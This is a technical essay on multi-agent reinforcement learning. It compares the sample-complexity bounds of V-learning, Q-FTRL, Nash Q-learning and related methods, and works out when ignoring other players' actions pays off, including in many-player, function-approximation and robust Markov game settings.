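The same framework covers Nash Q-learning, which solves the matrix game at each state instead of running a bandit-style rule. With known rules, its distance from equilibrium after $T$ iterations is at most about $H^4/T$, compared with $H^{7/2}/\sqrt T$ for V-learning. For $H=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds give $10^5$ iterations for Nash Q-learning and $10^9$ for V-learning. Neither bound grows with $AB$, so the joint-action table takes memory and computing time but does not increase the number of iterations.

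The factor $AB$ comes from using separate samples to estimate a separate number for each of the opponent's actions. Q-FTRL avoids this factor even though it learns Q-values, and Nash Q-learning avoids it when no sampling is needed.

### The crossover in self-play

When players learn from episodes, V-learning's bound is $H^5S\max(A,B)/\epsilon^2$, and the best bound for a joint-action table is $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$. Dividing the first by the second gives

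$$\frac{H^2\max(A,B)}{AB}=\frac{H^2}{\min(A,B)} .$$

The number of states and the accuracy cancel in the comparison of the two bounds. V-learning has the smaller bound only if both players have more than $H^2$ actions. That means more than 25 actions each in a five-step game and more than 2,500 each in a 50-step game.

The formula assumes a small $\epsilon$ because Nash-VI's second term, $H^3S^2AB/\epsilon$, is $S\epsilon$ times the first. The next table shows the results with and without this term for $H=10$, $S=50$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, in episodes and ignoring constants and logarithms.

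| Actions of the two players | Joint-action table, main term | Nash-VI, both terms | V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | $2\times10^9$ | $1.2\times10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 and 100 | $5\times10^{10}$ | $3\times10^{11}$ | $5\times10^{10}$ |
| 1,000 and 20 | $10^{11}$ | $6\times10^{11}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | $5\times10^{12}$ | $3\times10^{13}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ |

By the main terms alone, the joint-action table needs a fifth as many episodes as V-learning with 20 actions each, and ten times as many with 1,000 actions each. With both terms included, V-learning is slightly ahead even in the first row. At $\epsilon=0.001$, the second term would add only 5 per cent, and the simple rule would hold.

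The $H^2$ threshold comes from V-learning's current bound and is not inherent to ignoring the opponent's actions. With a simulator, Q-FTRL, which also ignores the opponent's actions, has a bound of $H^4S(A+B)$, compared with $H^4SAB$ for sampling every cell equally. Q-FTRL's bound is smaller whenever both players have at least two actions and at least one has three or more.

### The crossover in online play

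A learner that controls one player and sees the opponent's actions can use them, as Q-OL does, or ignore them, as V-OL does. (If the actions are hidden, it has no choice.) V-OL's regret bound of $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ grows faster with $K$ than Q-OL's $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$, but it doesn't depend on $B$. It is the lower of the two as long as

$$K<H^3SAB^3 .$$

V-OL's regret bound is informative only when $K>H^3SA$, because at $K=H^3SA$ it gives an average regret of $H$ per episode, the largest possible reward. At the upper end of the range where V-OL has the better bound, both bounds give an average regret of $H/B$. Ignoring the opponent's actions therefore gives the better guarantee only when an average regret above $H/B$ is acceptable.

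With 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions per player, avoiding the table pays off from a million to 8 billion episodes, and the average regret at 8 billion is 0.5 out of a possible 10. If the opponent has 100 actions, the upper limit rises to $10^{12}$ episodes, where the average regret is 0.1. Against ten opponents with ten actions each, $B$ is $10^{10}$, so the upper limit is too large to reach in practice.

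The November 2026 algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps many candidate value tables. Its bound is $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ is the number of states per step. This is $\sqrt{S/B}$ times Q-OL's bound for every $K$, so it is lower when the opponent has more actions than there are states per step. With 50 states per step, it is 1.6 times larger than Q-OL's if the opponent has 20 actions, and 4.5 times smaller if the opponent has 1,000. The algorithm is too slow to run, so the comparison applies only to learners with unlimited computing power. Its regret is also measured against the empirical Nash value, a harder benchmark than Q-OL's.

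The fast algorithm from the February 2026 paper has a bound of $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$ against an opponent that never changes policy. This is lower than Q-OL's bound by a factor of $\sqrt B$, regardless of the number of states. Q-OL's proven bound is the same for every opponent, although it may do better in practice against a fixed one.

### Constants, logarithms and experiments

All these crossovers compare upper bounds with unknown constants, so they do not predict how many episodes a method will take on a given game. For a single matrix game with 100 actions per player, the bandit method's 25-fold advantage disappeared when the constants were included.

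Logarithms can matter even more. Q-FTRL's bound contains the fourth power of a logarithm, which is about 2 million in the example game with a 1 per cent chance of failure. V-learning's bound contains a single logarithm, about 40. If the constants in the two theorems were equal, Q-FTRL's bound would be roughly 1,000 times larger than V-learning's, whereas without the logarithms it would be 50 times smaller. High powers of logarithms often come from the proof rather than the algorithm, so Q-FTRL may still be faster in practice.

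Its step sizes do suggest a real drawback, though. The proof uses a learning rate of $c\log N/(n-1+c\log N)$ in round $n$ of $N$, with $c$ at least 24, so after a million rounds the final table reflects mostly the latest 3,000. With V-learning's rate in a ten-step game, it would reflect mostly the latest 90,000 or so.

Experiments give little guidance on which family needs fewer episodes. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* reports tests on a game with two steps, four states and two actions per player, with first-step rewards about a tenth as large as second-step rewards. The players knew the rules, and the number of iterations $T$ ranged from 1,000 to 10 million. With V-learning's update, the distance from equilibrium fell like $T^{-0.57}$, slightly faster than the guaranteed $T^{-1/2}$. An "optimistic" version, which counts the latest losses twice because the next ones will probably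 be similar, reached $T^{-0.84}$, close to its proven rate of $T^{-5/6}$.

The third method in these tests, independent natural policy gradient, recomputes the state values from the players' latest policies instead of averaging them over time. With a fixed step size it did not appear to converge, and with a smaller one its distance fell only like $T^{-0.31}$. Its second-step policies improved normally, but its first-step policies kept oscillating around a wrong answer because the values they depended on never settled. The tests therefore support slow value updates, which both Nash Q-learning and V-learning use. They did not include Nash Q-learning or any learning from samples, so they cannot show whether the crossover at $H^2$ occurs.

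### More than two players

The case for ignoring other players' actions is much stronger when there are many players, as in the earlier example of ten players with ten actions each.

With more than two players, or with payoffs that are not opposed, the usual goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Learning a Nash equilibrium can also take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, as Gai and Shi (2026) recall in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*.

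According to Chen and colleagues, the simplest method with a joint-action table, which samples every cell equally often in a simulator, has a bound of $H^4S\prod_iA_i/\epsilon^2$ samples. Here $A_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$, so $\prod_iA_i$ is the number of joint actions. The bound for Q-FTRL replaces this product with the sum $\sum_iA_i$. V-learning has a bound of $H^6S\max_iA_i/\epsilon^2$ steps of play and doesn't need a simulator. The table shows these bounds for ten actions per player, with $H=10$, $S=50$ and $\epsilon=0.1$.

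| Players | Joint actions | Sampling every cell | Q-FTRL | V-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $5\times10^9$ | $10^9$ | $5\times10^{10}$ |
| 3 | 1,000 | $5\times10^{10}$ | $1.5\times10^9$ | $5\times10^{10}$ |
| 5 | 100,000 | $5\times10^{12}$ | $2.5\times10^9$ | $5\times10^{10}$ |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $5\times10^{17}$ | $5\times10^9$ | $5\times10^{10}$ |

In a ten-step game with ten actions per player, V-learning needs as many samples as the joint-action method at three players and ten million times fewer at ten. In general, it needs fewer samples when the other players have more than $H^2$ joint actions. With two actions per player, a ten-step game must have at least eight players to meet this condition, because seven others have 128 joint actions.

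V-learning's bound does not grow as players join, because one episode gives every player a sample at the same time. The player with the most actions learns most slowly and determines the total. In Q-FTRL, each player makes its own simulator calls, so the bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts. Chen and colleagues conjecture that some method with a simulator can also depend on the largest action count instead of the sum, which would make its bound a tenth of Q-FTRL's in the last row.

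A bound can be very large even if it doesn't contain the product of the players' action counts. The policies that V-learning outputs for a coarse correlated equilibrium depend on the history of the episode. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues found a method that learns Markov policies instead, and Gai and Shi list its bound as $H^{11}S^3\max_iA_i/\epsilon^3$. In the ten-player game that is about $10^{20}$, more than it would take to sample all $10^{10}$ joint actions at every state. Q-FTRL also outputs Markov policies and needs far fewer samples, but it requires the simulator.

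### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they don't help in games with too many states to list. A common remedy is linear function approximation, which describes each situation by $d$ numbers, called features, and learns one weight per feature instead of one value per table entry. Whether the learner must represent joint actions again depends on what the features describe.

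If the features describe a state and a joint action, there can be as many features as entries in the joint-action table. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature per entry, so the number of features is $d=S\prod_iA_i$. With 50 states and ten players who have ten actions each, $d=5\times10^{11}$. If each player instead has features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of the state and its own action, the same game needs only $S\max_iA_i=500$ features per player.

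Using the smaller set requires assuming that, whatever policies the other players use, player $i$'s expected reward and next-state probabilities are linear in $\phi_i(s,a_i)$. The weights may change with the others' policies, much as own-action values do. According to Gai and Shi, two groups used such features in 2023 to learn equilibria without an exponential dependence on the number of players. So avoiding the joint-action table still helps in large state spaces, provided that the game has good features of this kind.

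### Games with uncertain rules

The saving is harder to keep if the players want to guard against a simulator that does not match reality. In a robust Markov game, each player judges a policy by its worst expected reward over all transition rules close to the simulator's. In the standard version, "close" means that, for each state and joint action, the distribution of next states differs from the simulator's by at most $\rho$ in total variation distance. If $p$ is the simulator's distribution and $u(s')$ is the value of next state $s'$, the worst case is

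$$\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)=\min_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,u(s').$$

V-learning and Q-FTRL can average over the opponents' actions without seeing them because the expected value of the next state is linear in the transition distribution $p$. The worst-case value is not linear in $p$, so a single sampled next state no longer gives an unbiased estimate of it.

Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to show that averaging transitions over the opponents' actions before taking the worst case can change the result. Two next states are worth 0 and 1, and $\rho=1/2$. The opponents choose with equal probability between an action that leads to the first state and one that leads to the second. The worst cases for these two actions are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. If we average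 the transitions first, each state has probability 1/2, and the worst case moves all the probability to the state worth 0, giving 0. Wang also shows that no formula based on a single next state can give an unbiased estimate of the worst case for every $p$.

One way around this is to change which transitions count as close to the simulator's. In one such model, the real transitions follow the simulator's distribution with probability $1-\theta$ and lead to the worst state otherwise. The worst case is then linear in $p$ again. For this model, Wang lists a bound that has $\sum_iA_i$ and otherwise matches the joint-action bound for the standard model. Another model averages over the opponents' actions before it applies the worst case. Gai and Shi use this model with per-player features and prove a bound of $H^9d^3/\epsilon^4$ samples, which does not depend on the number of states.

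In November 2026, Wang removed the product of action counts from the standard model itself. The algorithm works backwards through the steps with a simulator, as Q-FTRL does. In each round, the players draw one joint action and the simulator returns a whole batch of next states for it. Each player computes the worst case for the distribution it sees in the batch and gives the result to its bandit algorithm. With $n$ next states in a batch, the average error is at most the range of $u$ divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states the game has. All players use the same batch, so the bound contains the largest action count and not the sum:

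$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S\max_iA_i\,H^5D^4}{\epsilon^4}\right),\qquad D=\max_i\min\{H,1/\rho_i\}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the value of $\rho$ for player $i$. The price is a factor of $1/\epsilon^4$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, because both the number of rounds and the size of each batch grow like $1/\epsilon^2$. Wang's comparison with the best joint-action bound gives a crossover at

$$\frac{\prod_iA_i}{\max_iA_i}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

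up to logarithmic factors. With $H=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\rho_i=1/2$ for every player, the right-hand side is 80,000. Players with ten actions each reach it once there are six of them. If $\rho_i$ is 0.1 or less, it takes nine. In a game with only two players, both would need more than 80,000 actions even in the easier case.
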